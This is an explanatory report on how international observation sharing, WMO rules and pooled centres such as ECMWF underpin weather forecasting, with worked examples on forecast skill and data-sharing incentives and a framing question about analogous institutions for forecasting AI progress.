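# International data sharing and pooled institutions in weather forecasting, and whether AI forecasting could have the same

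## Why one country's weather forecast needs every country's observations

Numerical weather prediction uses physical equations to compute the atmosphere's future from its present state. National weather services, the public bodies that each observe and forecast the weather for one country, rely on it for almost all their forecasts beyond the next few hours. It depends on unusual cooperation between states. Almost every country shares observations with the others, under rules that the services agree in the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency. European states also jointly fund the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which computes the weather of the whole globe. Forecasts have improved for decades. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) puts the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast at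 that time was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. The weather arrangement needs to be clear before asking whether people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) could have a similar one.

### The forecasting cycle

Around 1900 Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed treating the weather as an initial value problem, in which the future state of the air is calculated from its present state and the laws by which it changes. Lewis Fry Richardson set out the equations and a procedure for solving them in 1922, but *WMO Data Exchange* (Riishojgaard, Zillman and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the scheme was far beyond practical use at the time. Electronic computers made a much simpler version possible by 1950. Computed forecasts did not begin to beat human forecasters consistently until the 1970s.

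The work starts with observations. Stations on land, balloons, ships, buoys, aircraft and satellites measure pressure, temperature, humidity and wind, and the total runs to millions of observations a day, according to WMO's *How does the observing system work?*

A computer model divides the atmosphere into a grid and needs a starting value at every grid point, but these readings are dense over some regions and thin over others. The centre therefore combines them with a short earlier forecast to make an analysis, its best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. The earlier forecast supplies a first guess at every grid point. A computer then adjusts that guess towards readings taken over several hours, allowing for the likely errors in both and keeping the result physically consistent. Since 10 June 2026, ECMWF has included cloud radar readings from the EarthCARE satellite in this step.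 *A first*, an announcement by the European Space Agency (ESA), gives one example in which the radar readings greatly improved the position and height of an intense thunderstorm in the model's starting state.

Persson (2011), in *User guide to ECMWF forecast products*, attributed 80 to 85 per cent of the value of an analysis to the first guess and 15 to 20 per cent to the latest observations. But the first guess itself contains observations from previous days, which the model has carried forward, often from places far upwind. A lasting gap in the observing network therefore also makes the first guess worse.

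The model moves forward from the analysis in short time steps. At each step it solves equations for wind, pressure, density and temperature, and adds approximate terms for processes smaller than a grid box, such as those inside clouds. The systems that Bauer and colleagues described solve these equations at about half a billion points. Small errors in the starting state grow during the run, so centres run the model many times from slightly different starting states. The spread of this "ensemble" of runs shows how uncertain the forecast is. The model's output consists of averages over boxes of air, so forecasters and statistical corrections are still needed to produce a forecast for a particular town or airfield.

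Every day the centres compare their earlier forecasts with what happened over the whole globe. Bauer and colleagues regard this as a fundamental advantage over many other sciences, because a centre knows exactly where its forecasts succeeded and failed and can test any proposed change against that record. The newest short forecast then becomes the first guess for the next analysis.

### How the area that matters grows

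A country can forecast its weather with some skill for a few hours, or perhaps a day, using only observations from its own territory. Beyond a few days it needs data from the rest of the globe, which meteorologists have known for nearly a hundred years, as Riishojgaard and colleagues note. One reason is that weather moves. Another is that improvements and errors in a forecast often spread downstream faster than the highs and lows themselves.

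According to Persson, a two-day forecast for Europe can depend on starting conditions over most of the North Atlantic, and a five-day forecast also depends on conditions over North America and the easternmost North Pacific. Errors over Europe at day three typically began over eastern North America, and in rare cases forecasters have traced a failure at day seven back beyond the eastern Pacific.

A forecast for Europe can go wrong because of errors that begin over the Pacific. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 misplaced a wave in the westerly winds over Europe. Bauer and colleagues traced the wave back to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations are scarce and the forecast had already gone badly wrong after 24 hours. A rerun pulled the model's values over that stretch of ocean towards later analyses of the actual weather, and the error over Europe fell by about half. This is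 a single case, and the rerun used information that no forecaster has in advance.

A country that runs a detailed model of only its own region still depends on observations from elsewhere. The model needs observations only for the area it covers, but it also needs values along its edges for the whole length of the forecast, and these typically come from a global model. Global forecasting could not begin until global data were available. The United States began the first routine global forecasts on 18 September 1974, which Riishojgaard and colleagues attribute to the international exchange of ground-based observations, along with American satellites and faster computers.

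A gap in observations over one country harms forecasts elsewhere too. *The WMO Global Basic Observing Network (GBON)* makes this point about surface observations, and WMO's *Why do we need observations?* adds that no single country can supply what forecasts need. Yet each state decides for itself what it measures. CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* reports that the United States stopped or reduced balloon launches at 13 or more of its nearly 100 sites in mid-March 2025, and that the National Weather Service was later ordered to return to two launches a day. The Standard's *US climate cuts hurting global science* reports ECMWF's complaint that American cuts had hindered the sharing of observations that forecasters use around the globe.

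Nobody had measured a decline in forecast quality after the cuts by July 2026, according to *Your weather app could soon develop blind spots* (2026), a Korea Times opinion column that otherwise warns about them. The meteorologists it quotes fear a missed storm more than a visible drop in average scores.

Experiments at ECMWF make the lack of a visible drop less surprising. In *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026), Niels Bormann and colleagues reran forecasts for a summer and a winter, withholding one class of observation at a time across the whole globe. In one run they removed almost all non-satellite observations. Forecasts got worse every time, but the largest losses outside the tropics came to only about six hours of skill at day five, even in the more sensitive of the two models they tested. The observing systems overlap, so the remaining ones make up for much of what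 is removed. The experiments don't show how much skill forecasts would lose if every instrument over one continent were removed. The case for worldwide exchange rests on coverage and doesn't require every station to matter.

### Forecast skill and anomaly correlation

Forecast skill is how much better a forecast is than a simple reference, such as the average for the season. Anyone can predict that January in Berlin will be colder than July, so a good score should give no credit for it. ECMWF (2015), in an appendix to Persson's guide, warns that comparing forecasts directly with observations can give misleadingly high correlations because both follow the seasons. Meteorologists therefore subtract the seasonal average from both before comparing them.

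The result is the anomaly correlation, a score of how well forecast departures from the seasonal average match those that occurred. Centres often compute it for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five kilometres up, where the large-scale flow shows clearly. Write $f_i$ for the forecast departure at grid point $i$, $o_i$ for the observed departure (in practice usually taken from the later analysis), and $w_i$ for the weight of that point. For a single date, the formula in *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a common test for weather models, is then

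$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i o_i}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i w_i f_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i w_i o_i^2\right)}}$$

Suppose three equally weighted grid points have forecast departures of 2, −1 and 1, and observed departures of 1, −2 and 1. The products add up to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The squares add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 for the forecast and 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 for the observations, so the denominator is √(6 × 6) = 6. The score is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scores range from −1 for an exactly reversed pattern to 1 for a perfect match. A forecast that repeats the seasonal average has no departures to correlate, and by convention it scores 0.

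A forecast is customarily considered useful if it scores at least 0.6, a threshold based on experience rather than theory. Below that, according to ECMWF's current guide for forecasters, the predicted positions of large weather systems no longer have value. Bauer and colleagues say that a score above 0.8 indicates high accuracy. The score of ECMWF's main single forecast now typically falls to 0.6 at around day eight or nine, and that of its ensemble average at around day ten.

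Some algebra shows why the line lies above 0.5. Suppose that forecast and observed departures have the same typical size $A$ (the root of their mean square). The mean squared error of the forecast is then $2A^2(1-\mathrm{ACC})$, while always forecasting the seasonal average gives $A^2$. The two errors are equal at a score of 0.5, where the forecast is no more accurate than the seasonal average, as ECMWF also notes. At a score of 0, the forecast's typical error is 41 per cent larger than that of the seasonal average. In the example $A^2$ is 2, so the forecast has a mean squared error of 2/3, against 2 for the seasonal average.

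The anomaly correlation does not change when all the forecast departures are scaled up equally. If those in the example were twice as large, at 4, −2 and 2, the score would still be 0.83, but the mean squared error would rise to 10/3, worse than that of the seasonal average. Centres therefore publish error sizes beside it. The score also depends on which version of the formula is used. In its routine scoring, ECMWF first subtracts the mean over the area from each set of departures, so a forecast does not lose marks for being too high or too low everywhere by the same amount. This version gives 0.94 for the three points above. The difference is small over real areas with little overall bias, but two centres can compare their scores only if they have agreed on the formula.

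The analysis used to check a forecast is itself partly the product of a model, so a very short forecast and the analysis may share the same errors. For this reason, Bormann and colleagues looked only at forecasts of two days and longer.

### Public goods and members-only goods

A temperature reading from Iceland is just as useful to Japan after Brazil has used it. Economists call a good that many can use at once a public good if anyone can use it without paying, and a club good, or members-only good, if its owners reserve it for those who pay.

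Weather data can be of either kind, and a password or a licence fee turns one into the other. In the 1980s and 1990s, some countries started charging for data that they had previously exchanged freely. A single institution can also supply both kinds. In 2015, according to Persson's guide, ECMWF reserved hourly forecasts up to 90 hours ahead and two additional runs a day for members of an optional programme. The programme was called Boundary Conditions, after the edge values that regional models need.

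States are tempted to use a public good while contributing little to it, whereas a members-only good secures its funding but shuts out those who cannot pay. The temptation is weaker than usual with observations, because a country wants readings from its own territory anyway for the first day of its forecast. Excluding a country is also riskier than usual, since it may be upwind of the members.

### Machine-learned weather models and AI forecasting

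"AI forecasting" now refers to two quite different subjects. One is weather forecasting with machine-learned models, which are trained on past analyses. These usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which covers past decades using one fixed, modern system. ECMWF has run a machine-learned model operationally since 25 February 2025. In tests by Bormann and colleagues, its errors in the middle and upper part of the weather-bearing atmosphere were mostly 10 to 25 per cent smaller than those of the physics-based model.

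Despite this success, the model still needs shared observations. It learned from analyses that relied on decades of exchanged data, and each of its forecasts starts from an analysis that the physics-based system produces. When the researchers withheld observations, it usually lost more accuracy than the physics-based model, though it remained better overall. In the tropics, its loss was up to twice as large in percentage terms.

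AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. It is about a technology and the companies that build it, not the weather. For example, a forecaster might estimate the longest programming task an AI system will be able to finish unaided two years from now.

The weather cycle gives forecasters a common description of the present, assembled from data that many different owners hold, and a regular check of each forecast against the outcome. The comparison with AI depends on whether people who forecast AI progress lack these things and, if they do, whether some organisation could supply them. Candidates include trend trackers, which are organisations outside the AI companies that compile public figures on progress, and AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The answer depends partly on how much of the improvement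 in weather forecasts came from sharing, and how much came from better science and faster computers, which each country might have bought for itself.

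## How the World Weather Watch collects and moves observations

Most of this sharing happens through the World Weather Watch, a WMO programme that joins the stations, communication links and forecasting centres of individual countries into one system. National weather services own and run the equipment, and through WMO they agree when to measure, how to record the results and where to send them.

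### From the telegraph to the first satellites

Meteorologists exchanged readings across borders long before they could forecast from them. *Meteorological Networks* (Sebestyen, 1982) describes an eighteenth-century network of 36 stations, headquartered in Mannheim, that included the university observatory at Buda in Hungary. Early weather maps relied on reports sent by post. The electric telegraph, invented around 1840, let meteorologists collect reports quickly enough to forecast from them. In 1873, a conference in Vienna arranged standard ways of observing and an exchange by telegraph. The International Meteorological Organization, an association of the heads of weather services, dates from that year. WMO, which governments set up by treaty, replaced it in 1950.

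Large parts of the globe still had few weather observations when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. The United States launched the first dedicated weather satellite, TIROS-1, on 1 April 1960. Satellites could fill some of the gaps. They also brought the weather to the attention of the United Nations, which was working out how states should cooperate in space. In resolution 1721 of 20 December 1961, the General Assembly unanimously asked WMO to report on how states could organise and pay for better forecasting. The Assembly also wanted to know more about whether the weather could be changed on a large scale.

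The American meteorologist Harry Wexler and his Soviet colleague Viktor Bugaev helped write the report. Wexler introduced the name World Weather Watch, and Bugaev described its aim as ensuring that "any country could receive meteorological information on any scale". The report also covered weather modification but focused on practical matters: observations from the whole globe, centres to process them, and a telecommunication system to connect everyone. The General Assembly welcomed the report in resolution 1802 of December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

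The World Meteorological Congress, the assembly of WMO's members, approved the idea in April 1963 and set up a development fund and a planning unit. It adopted the first plan, for 1968 to 1971, in 1967, according to WMO's *The World Weather Watch at 50*. Some accounts, including Sebestyen's, therefore date the programme to that year. The Congress treated the Watch as an extension of the services' existing plans. This probably made the Watch easier to accept, since no government had to hand over a station.

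### Three parts on three levels

The Global Observing System consists of everything that measures the weather. According to *Pioneering the Collection and Exchange of Meteorological Data* (Branski, 2010), about 8,000 land stations and 4,000 ships made standard surface observations in the mid-1960s. Only about a tenth of the land stations and a few of the ships also measured the air above them. Some 3,000 aircraft added readings, and satellites observed clouds. By 2010, members had added roughly 3,000 land stations and 1,200 drifting buoys, as well as automatic stations, radars and more satellites.

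The Global Telecommunication System carries observations to the forecasting centres and brings maps and forecasts back. In the mid-1970s, it moved about 3.5 million characters and 50 to 70 weather charts a day. The Global Data-processing and Forecasting System is the network of centres that turn observations into analyses and forecasts. A country can use these centres' results without buying its own large computer.

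Centres work at world, regional and national levels. Around 1980 the world centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne computed the large-scale weather, with Melbourne responsible for the southern hemisphere. About 25 regional centres, including Cairo, Nairobi, New Delhi and Tokyo, produced more detailed forecasts for their own regions. National centres collected observations from their own territory and used the results they received in return to forecast for their own public.

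A national centre sends its observations to a regional telecommunication hub, and a main trunk circuit connects the hubs with the world centres. Linking each of WMO's 193 members directly to every other would take 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528 connections, whereas a network that branches out from hubs can reach them all with about 200. But many countries then depend on a single hub, so WMO's guidelines called for alternative routes. Planners also aimed to keep every channel at or below 60 per cent of its daily capacity.

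### One balloon sounding, from Budapest to the world

Sebestyen's figures for Hungary around 1980 let us follow a single balloon sounding through the system. Balloon stations around the world aim to take soundings at midnight and midday Universal Time (the modern successor to Greenwich time). The ascent can take about two hours, so a station releases the balloon somewhat early. The balloon carries a radiosonde, a small package of instruments that hangs beneath it and radios temperature, pressure and humidity to the ground. The station works out the wind from the balloon's drift.

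The station then turns the readings into a coded message. In the traditional code, a typical passage is 50558 15756 27035. The 50 stands for the level at which pressure has fallen to 500 hectopascals, and 558 for its height, 5,580 metres. The second group gives a temperature of −15.7 °C, with the odd third digit showing that the value is below zero. Its last two digits mean that the air would have to cool by another six degrees before moisture began to condense. The third group gives a wind from due west (270 degrees) at 35 knots. A forecaster in any country could read this without knowing Hungarian. Weather services have been replacing the code with a binary format that has room for many more levels.

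The national centre in Budapest had to finish collecting reports within 15 minutes of the stations filing them. Its computer stored the reports and forwarded them to Prague over a leased telephone line that carried 1,200 bits a second. A message of 1,500 characters would have taken about ten seconds on that line, compared with nearly four minutes on the 50-baud telegraph lines that much of the network still used.

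The main trunk circuit ran from Prague through Offenbach in West Germany, Paris, and Bracknell in England, then by satellite to Washington. Computers along the way checked the sequence of messages, passed them on and usually kept the data for about a day. Observations from every station in Hungary reached Washington within an hour, and those from American ships in the Atlantic reached Budapest within 40 minutes.

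These computers checked whether a message was complete and correctly addressed. Forecasting centres check whether its contents are plausible. Height, pressure and temperature in a sounding must fit together physically, and each reading must lie reasonably close to the first guess from the earlier forecast. A common test rejects a reading $y$ if it differs too much from the first guess $x_b$:

$$|y-x_b|>k\sqrt{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

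Here $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_b$ are the typical errors of the observation and the first guess, and $k$ sets how strict the test is. If the first guess for the Budapest sounding is −14.9 °C, both typical errors are 1 °C and $k$ is 4, the limit is 5.7 °C. The reported −15.7 °C differs from the first guess by 0.8 °C and passes. If a transmission error changes the third digit of 15756 from 7 to 6, the temperature becomes +15.6 °C, which is 30.5 °C from the first guess, and the centre rejects it. The test can also reject a correct reading in a storm that the earlier forecast missed.

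A sounding that passes still has to arrive before the centre starts work. In the early 1980s, ECMWF received observations from the network through Bracknell and Offenbach, each link backing up the other. It started its ten-day forecast at 21.30, so the midday sounding from Budapest had hours to arrive. Reports from places with worse connections needed that time. The trunk link between Moscow and Cairo, for example, ran over shortwave radio at 50 baud. Forecasting centres now start within a few hours of the observation time. A report that misses the start can still enter a later analysis and improve the first guess for the next forecast.

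### Why the measurements have to match

Exchanging weather readings between Hungary and the United States is useful only if the readings are comparable, which first requires a common schedule. Weather stations report at internationally fixed times because a map made from readings taken at different hours would mix changes over time with differences between places.

Shared observations also need common units and definitions. A barometer 500 metres above the sea reads nearly 60 hectopascals lower than one at the coast, which is more than the difference between most neighbouring highs and lows, so stations usually convert their readings to the equivalent pressure at sea level. A ten-metre error in a station's recorded height shifts the converted pressure by about 1.2 hectopascals, so other countries need an accurate description of the station as well as its readings. In the 1950s, WMO members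 adopted common scales and codes, including numbers for things observers judge by eye, such as cloud type.

Small errors in calibration can also distort the picture. A traditional radiosonde measures pressure and temperature, and the station calculates the height between two pressure levels $p_1$ and $p_2$ from the average temperature $T$ of the air between them, in kelvins:

$$\Delta z=\frac{RT}{g}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

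$R$ is the gas constant for air and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so $R/g$ is about 29.3 metres per kelvin. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, the natural logarithm of the pressure ratio is 0.69. If one country's instruments read one degree too warm throughout that layer, the calculated height of the 500-hectopascal level will be 29.3 × 0.69, or about 20 metres, too high. On a map, the error would look like a slight rise in pressure that stops at the border. A separate WMO programme sets technical standards for instruments and trains people in developing countries to meet them.

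The standards also cover transmission, with agreed message formats, deadlines, backup routes and monitoring. Under newer rules, members should also publish a description of each dataset, including who produced it and on what terms others may use it. These standards allow a forecasting centre to process reports from a country it has never dealt with.

### Who pays

According to WMO's *World Weather Watch*, member states and territories own, build and operate the system's facilities, so each country pays for its own stations and balloons, its national centre and its connection to the network. Regional and world centres also serve other countries, but their host states run them. WMO coordinates the system, sets standards, and provides training and some technical help.

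Equipment stayed national partly because the Watch brought together facilities that national weather services already controlled, most of which also served other purposes. A station at an airfield, for example, serves the pilots there and adds to the country's own climate record. Sharing therefore adds only the cost of coding and sending the observations. Because the stations are national, WMO cannot reopen one that a government closes.

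Satellites are much harder to pay for in this way. Sebestyen put the cost of operating and maintaining the American weather satellites at about $150 million a year in the early 1980s, which only rich countries or groups of countries could afford. The free exchange also covered computed forecasts, but Sebestyen noticed a shift towards services for paying users. Argos, which relays data from ocean buoys, already charged according to use.

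He expected satellites to make rich countries less dependent on their neighbours' stations, while poorer countries would still need both data and forecasts from the rich ones. The experiments by Bormann and colleagues lend this some support, since forecasts outside the tropics lost fairly little accuracy with almost all non-satellite observations removed. But the satellites belong to several states and groups of states, so the United States has not become self-sufficient. The exchange has instead become more unequal, with a few satellite owners contributing a large share of the data everyone uses.

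### Exchange during the Cold War

East and West routinely exchanged observations every day. The trunk circuit crossed the Iron Curtain between Prague and Offenbach, and Moscow and Washington were both world centres. The Hungarian service based its short-range forecasts partly on computed forecasts it received free from Washington, Offenbach and Moscow. Both sides also took part in the 1979 Global Weather Experiment, a year of unusually thorough observation.

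The political division of Europe showed mainly in the equipment that centres used. Western European centres corrected transmission errors with software, while Eastern European centres used hardware. Most Eastern European centres connected to the network with modems and terminals built in their own countries, but Prague switched its messages with two American computers from Control Data Corporation, the same model that Vienna used.

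The weather service in Budapest had an IBM computer, but American export-licence restrictions meant that IBM could not supply the message-switching software and the service could not connect the computer to Hungary's public telex network. The service's own programmers spent two years writing the software. The system started work in 1978, and Sebestyen reports that it then ran day and night with a reliability of more than 99 per cent.

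Delays also occurred within the Eastern bloc. In the early 1970s, the telegraph circuit between Budapest and Moscow was busy for 23 hours a day, and observations from Ukraine arrived in Budapest two to three hours late. Faster lines and computers did more to reduce these delays than diplomacy could have.

Sebestyen's working paper had received only limited review, and its most detailed evidence comes from one country. Control Data, whose computers several of the centres used, helped pay for the study. Still, the paper lists the circuits, their speeds and the machines at either end, so it is good evidence that routine exchange took place, though it does not establish that either side shared everything it measured.

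Governments have often treated weather reports as military secrets in wartime, so the exchange was not inevitable. It most likely lasted because each side needed the other's observations. Weather in the middle latitudes moves mostly from west to east, so observations from the Atlantic and western Europe helped Soviet forecasters, and observations from Siberia helped forecasters in North America. Sebestyen describes the network's principle as free contribution and free use, resting on mutual dependence. Neither side had to trust the other's intentions much, because each could check incoming reports against its own forecasts and the weather that later arrived.

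### WIS 2.0 and the move to the internet

The telecommunication network entered service in 1971, and in 2010 Branski described it as still mainly passing messages between fixed addresses. It worked well for weather services but was hard for anyone else to use. In 2007, WMO added a searchable catalogue and a shared data store, which it says had limited success. WIS 2.0, the second version of the WMO Information System, is now replacing the old network. It has been operational since January 2025 and uses the public internet instead of private links.

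Under the new system, a weather service puts each new observation on a server called a node, which sends a short notice with a link to the data. Computers called global brokers repeat the notice to everyone who subscribes to its topic, such as surface observations from Canada. WMO (2024) compares the mechanism to WhatsApp. A forecasting centre should subscribe to more than one broker in case one fails, and its software discards the duplicate notices.

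Members must exchange core data free of charge and without conditions on use. Several large centres run global caches, which copy these data from the node and send out their own notices. Users then download from a cache, so a small weather service doesn't need a connection fast enough to supply the whole world. Data outside the core category can stay on the owner's server behind a licence or a registration page, which lets the same network carry both public and restricted data.

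WMO also offers free software, wis2box, for setting up a node. WMO (2026) says the software lets a country join within hours rather than months, but this refers to installation, not to keeping stations and power supplies running. At the end of June 2026, 89 of the 116 nodes in operation used wis2box.

WMO's *WIS2 Operational Newsletter (No.3)* (2026) lists 92 of 193 members, or 48 per cent, as connected on 30 June 2026. Those members had 116 nodes, because some have more than one. Press reports have given the number of connected members as both 89 and 115, and the higher figure may be a count of nodes.

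| WMO region | Members | Members with at least one node | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Africa | 53 | 32 | 60% |
| Asia | 34 | 12 | 35% |
| South America | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| South-West Pacific | 22 | 9 | 41% |
| Europe | 50 | 13 | 26% |
| World | 193 | 92 | 48% |

Europe comes last, although it has some of the world's best-equipped weather services. The table measures the move to a new network, not willingness to share. A service with a working connection to the old network has less reason to hurry, and gateways pass data between the two systems during the changeover. Whether a member has a node therefore doesn't show whether it is sending all the data it should.

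In November 2026, WMO's Infrastructure Commission approved technical regulations for WIS 2.0. The commission also launched the next phase of a global standard for collecting data from observing equipment (WMO, 2026). Before a new node goes live, one of the system's main centres tests whether it meets the specifications. By the end of June, 12 of the 15 main centres, including those in Beijing, Moscow and Washington, had run such tests.

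WMO's draft plan of 2024 called for up to 90 per cent of members to move by 2030 and for the old network to close by 2033. Reaching 90 per cent by the end of 2030 would require 82 more members to move, or about nine every six months. In the first half of 2026, 21 new nodes came into service, 14 of them at national centres, including those of Russia, Mexico and Nepal. That pace would be enough if it held. However, not every new node brings in a new member, and the countries that find the move hardest may well move last.

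## The rules of free exchange and how far they are kept

A network that can carry both free and restricted data does not determine which observations a country must give away. WMO's founding convention of 1947 commits members to promote the exchange of observations but does not list what they must send. For about four decades, weather services mostly sent each other their data without charge as a matter of custom. In the 1980s several governments began to doubt that free exchange made financial sense.

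### The dispute over selling data

Taxes had traditionally paid for most weather services, but governments that were privatising other public services now wanted their forecasters to cover part of their costs by charging customers such as airlines, broadcasters and power companies. Britain made its Met Office a semi-independent agency in 1990, and New Zealand turned its forecasting service into a state-owned company in 1992. Riishojgaard and colleagues write that weather services began competing with private firms, that tensions grew between services that had long cooperated, and that researchers had to pay for data they used to receive free.

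Free exchange made selling harder for weather services. Suppose a European service sells detailed forecasts to shipping companies at home and also shares its observations free with every other service. A private firm can get those observations from a foreign service that passes everything on, and then offer the same shipping companies a cheaper forecast because it hasn't paid for the stations. The European service can protect its sales only by holding data back or by controlling what the recipients do with them.

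The United States was the most prominent defender of free exchange. Federal government works carry no copyright there, and a large private weather industry had grown up using free public data. Many poorer countries also had an interest in free exchange, since they relied on data and forecasts from abroad and had little to sell. Several western European services, whose governments expected them to raise revenue, wanted the right to charge. ECMWF, which European states owned jointly, also sold forecasts.

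At the World Meteorological Congress in 1995, delegates who supported free exchange thought that international cooperation in meteorology would collapse without it. Their opponents thought that selling data was desirable, or at least inevitable, and that WMO needed new rules to allow for it. The opponents had a fair point, since taxpayers had no obvious reason to subsidise foreign companies, and income from sales might keep open a station that a tight budget would otherwise close. But one country's observations are hard to price, because a forecaster can use them only together with everyone else's.

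According to Riishojgaard and colleagues, the Congress faced the prospect of a complete breakdown of data exchange and a global "data war". After long negotiations, the delegates unanimously adopted Resolution 40, which made the free exchange of "essential" data a fundamental principle of WMO.

### Resolution 40 and its gaps

Essential data were those that weather services need to protect life and property. The minimum list included surface reports every six hours from an agreed set of stations, all available balloon soundings, and reports from ships and aircraft. Members had to provide essential data free and without restriction. Under the same resolution, they should also provide "additional" data, but they could set conditions on re-exporting them commercially from the receiving country. Researchers and teachers should have free access to both kinds of data for non-commercial work.

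The compromise probably held because global forecasts and local sales depended on different data. A station that reports every hour produces 24 reports a day, and the minimum list covered four of them. Those four met much of a global centre's needs with the models of the time. A private forecaster who wanted to predict fog at a nearby airport needed the other 20. A weather service could therefore keep exchanging data and still protect much of its market.

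The same feature made the agreement go out of date. Forecasting centres learned to use readings taken at any hour, but members had promised to share only the six-hourly ones. Resolution 40 also covered river, ocean and climate data poorly. WMO agreed a separate resolution on river and other water data in 1999, the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission adopted its own rules for ocean data in 2003, and a later WMO resolution covered climate data. Of WMO's three resolutions, only Resolution 40 required members to exchange a minimum set of data.

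In answers to members' questions, WMO (2021) blamed outdated policy for a gradual erosion of exchange. It said a map of the surface pressure readings that reached global centres on 27 April 2021 showed that members were interpreting the rules very inconsistently.

### The Unified Data Policy of 2021

A WMO study group recommended a single new data policy in February 2020. More than 1,200 people took part in a conference on it that November, and the Congress adopted the policy in October 2021. It replaced the earlier WMO resolutions on weather, water and climate data and also covered the oceans, snow and ice, atmospheric composition, and space weather.

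| | Resolution 40 (1995) | Unified Data Policy (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Weather | Seven fields, including weather, water, climate and oceans |
| Members "shall" provide | Essential data | Core data |
| Members "should" provide | Additional data | Recommended data |
| Conditions that members may set | On commercial re-export of additional data | On the use of recommended data |
| Place of the detailed list | Annex to the resolution | Technical regulations |

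WMO uses "shall" for duties and "should" for good practice. It describes sharing core data as standard practice and sharing recommended data as best practice. A country may therefore charge for recommended data or require a licence, although the policy calls on it to state its conditions openly and give public researchers and teachers free access for non-commercial purposes.

The policy also tightened the meaning of "free and unrestricted". In 1995 the phrase meant without charge and without discrimination between recipients, though a service could still recover the cost of copying and delivery. Under the new definition, anyone may use, reuse and share the data without charge or conditions. A company in Singapore, for example, may sell a forecast built on core data from Kenya without paying Kenya. The policy encourages users to name their source when a provider reasonably asks, but does not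 require it.

WMO's technical regulations set the detailed duties, such as the spacing of stations and the timing of reports. If models came to need pressure readings every half hour, the Congress could amend one regulation without reopening the whole policy. WMO (2021) expects this to take much less effort because the subject is narrower. The arrangement probably also made the policy easier to accept, because members could agree on a broad principle in 2021 and argue over particular datasets later.

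For the same reason, adoption by itself changed rather little. WMO told members before the vote that the policy would in principle create no new obligation to exchange data and that they had no deadline for implementing it. The approved text goes further by acknowledging, in its opening part, governments' right to choose how, and how far, they make data available under their own laws, once they have done their utmost to carry out the Congress's decisions (WMO, 2021). The sentence ends with a warning that "without reciprocity, international data exchange cannot be sustained".

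A government that wants to withhold core data can appeal to national law. The Congress asked WMO's secretariat to monitor how members carry out the policy and report on it, but set no fine or suspension for those that fall short. The word "shall" in the policy is therefore weaker than it would be in a domestic statute, and the exchange depends on the members' own interests.

### Why states share without sanctions

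An invented example with ten countries shows why a country might be tempted to sell its weather data and why it might hold back. Each country gains 1 a year from the data of each other country that shares. It can also earn 3 a year by selling its own data to private customers, but only if it withholds that data from the exchange. If all ten share, each gains 9. If all ten sell, each gets 3. If one sells while the others share, it gets 12 and the other nine drop to 8 each.

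The lone seller does well until the others retaliate. Suppose they take $n$ years to react and then stop sending it data, which leaves it with only its sales. Over $T$ years, sharing is the better choice if

$$9T>12n+3(T-n),\quad\text{or}\quad T>1.5\,n$$

A government gains from selling its data only if it looks less than three years ahead when the delay is two years, or less than nine months ahead when the delay is six months. Quick detection therefore matters more than a severe penalty. Weather services detect gaps quickly because forecasting centres notice missing reports every day and a public WMO website shows which stations have reported.

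A collapse would be hard to reverse. Once all ten countries sell, a country that resumes sharing alone gives up its 3 and receives nothing in return. All ten would have to resume sharing together, through the sort of negotiation that had just failed. This may help explain why delegates who disagreed sharply in 1995 still voted unanimously.

Retaliation is more complicated in practice than in the example. Core data are open to everyone, so the other services can hardly shut out a single country. If they closed the whole exchange instead, each of the nine would fall from 8 to 3, which makes the threat hard to believe. Countries also have unequal amounts to withhold, so an island with two stations could do far less damage than the owner of several satellites.

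Fear of retaliation is therefore unlikely to be the only reason countries share. A country that sends its readings to the global centres gets back forecasts that include them. WMO compares an analysis to a jigsaw puzzle with its pieces scattered over many countries, and a piece that isn't shared adds nothing to the picture. WMO expects more sharing to improve forecasts most where observations are now scarce, which is often in the country that has been sharing little. If, for example, better forecasts at home add 4 to a country's benefit from sharing its data, it gets 13 by sharing and 12 by selling, so it has no reason to sell even if nobody retaliates.

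Selling data has also become less tempting. Many governments have decided to open their taxpayer-funded data because they expect wide use to produce more economic value than licence fees would. WMO says that numerous economic studies support this view, although it has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Sharing a station's data also costs little once the station is running.

All these incentives apply to countries that have data and might withhold them, so they don't help where there is no working station.

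### The Global Basic Observing Network

Riishojgaard and colleagues note that observation coverage shrank in many parts of the world, especially in developing countries, over the two decades before 2021. WMO responded with the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON), a minimum set of stations whose reports members must exchange. Its designers set the spacing of stations for the whole globe, where WMO had previously left more of that decision to countries and regions.

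EUCOS, the joint observing programme of European weather services, reproduces the rule for stations on land. The stations must be no more than 200 kilometres apart, and members should aim for 100 kilometres. The stations must report every hour and measure pressure, temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation, as well as snow depth where there is snow. For balloon stations, the basic standard is a spacing of 500 kilometres and two soundings a day.

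A grid with 200-kilometre spacing has one station for every 40,000 square kilometres. Ethiopia covers about 1.1 million square kilometres, so it needs roughly 28 surface stations. It also needs four or five balloon stations. At 100 kilometres it would need about 110 surface stations, because halving the distance quadruples the number. None of this looks expensive compared with the networks of western Europe. The difficulty is reporting every hour, which requires power, a data connection and someone to repair the instruments all year round.

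Few countries meet the whole standard. According to WMO's *Early Warnings for All* (2025), 9 per cent of members, or about 17 of the 193, fully complied in the second quarter of 2025. The share was 29 per cent for surface stations alone and 12 per cent for balloon stations alone. About one member in six had no station reporting in WMO's monitoring system. None of the countries on the UN's list of least developed countries fully complied.

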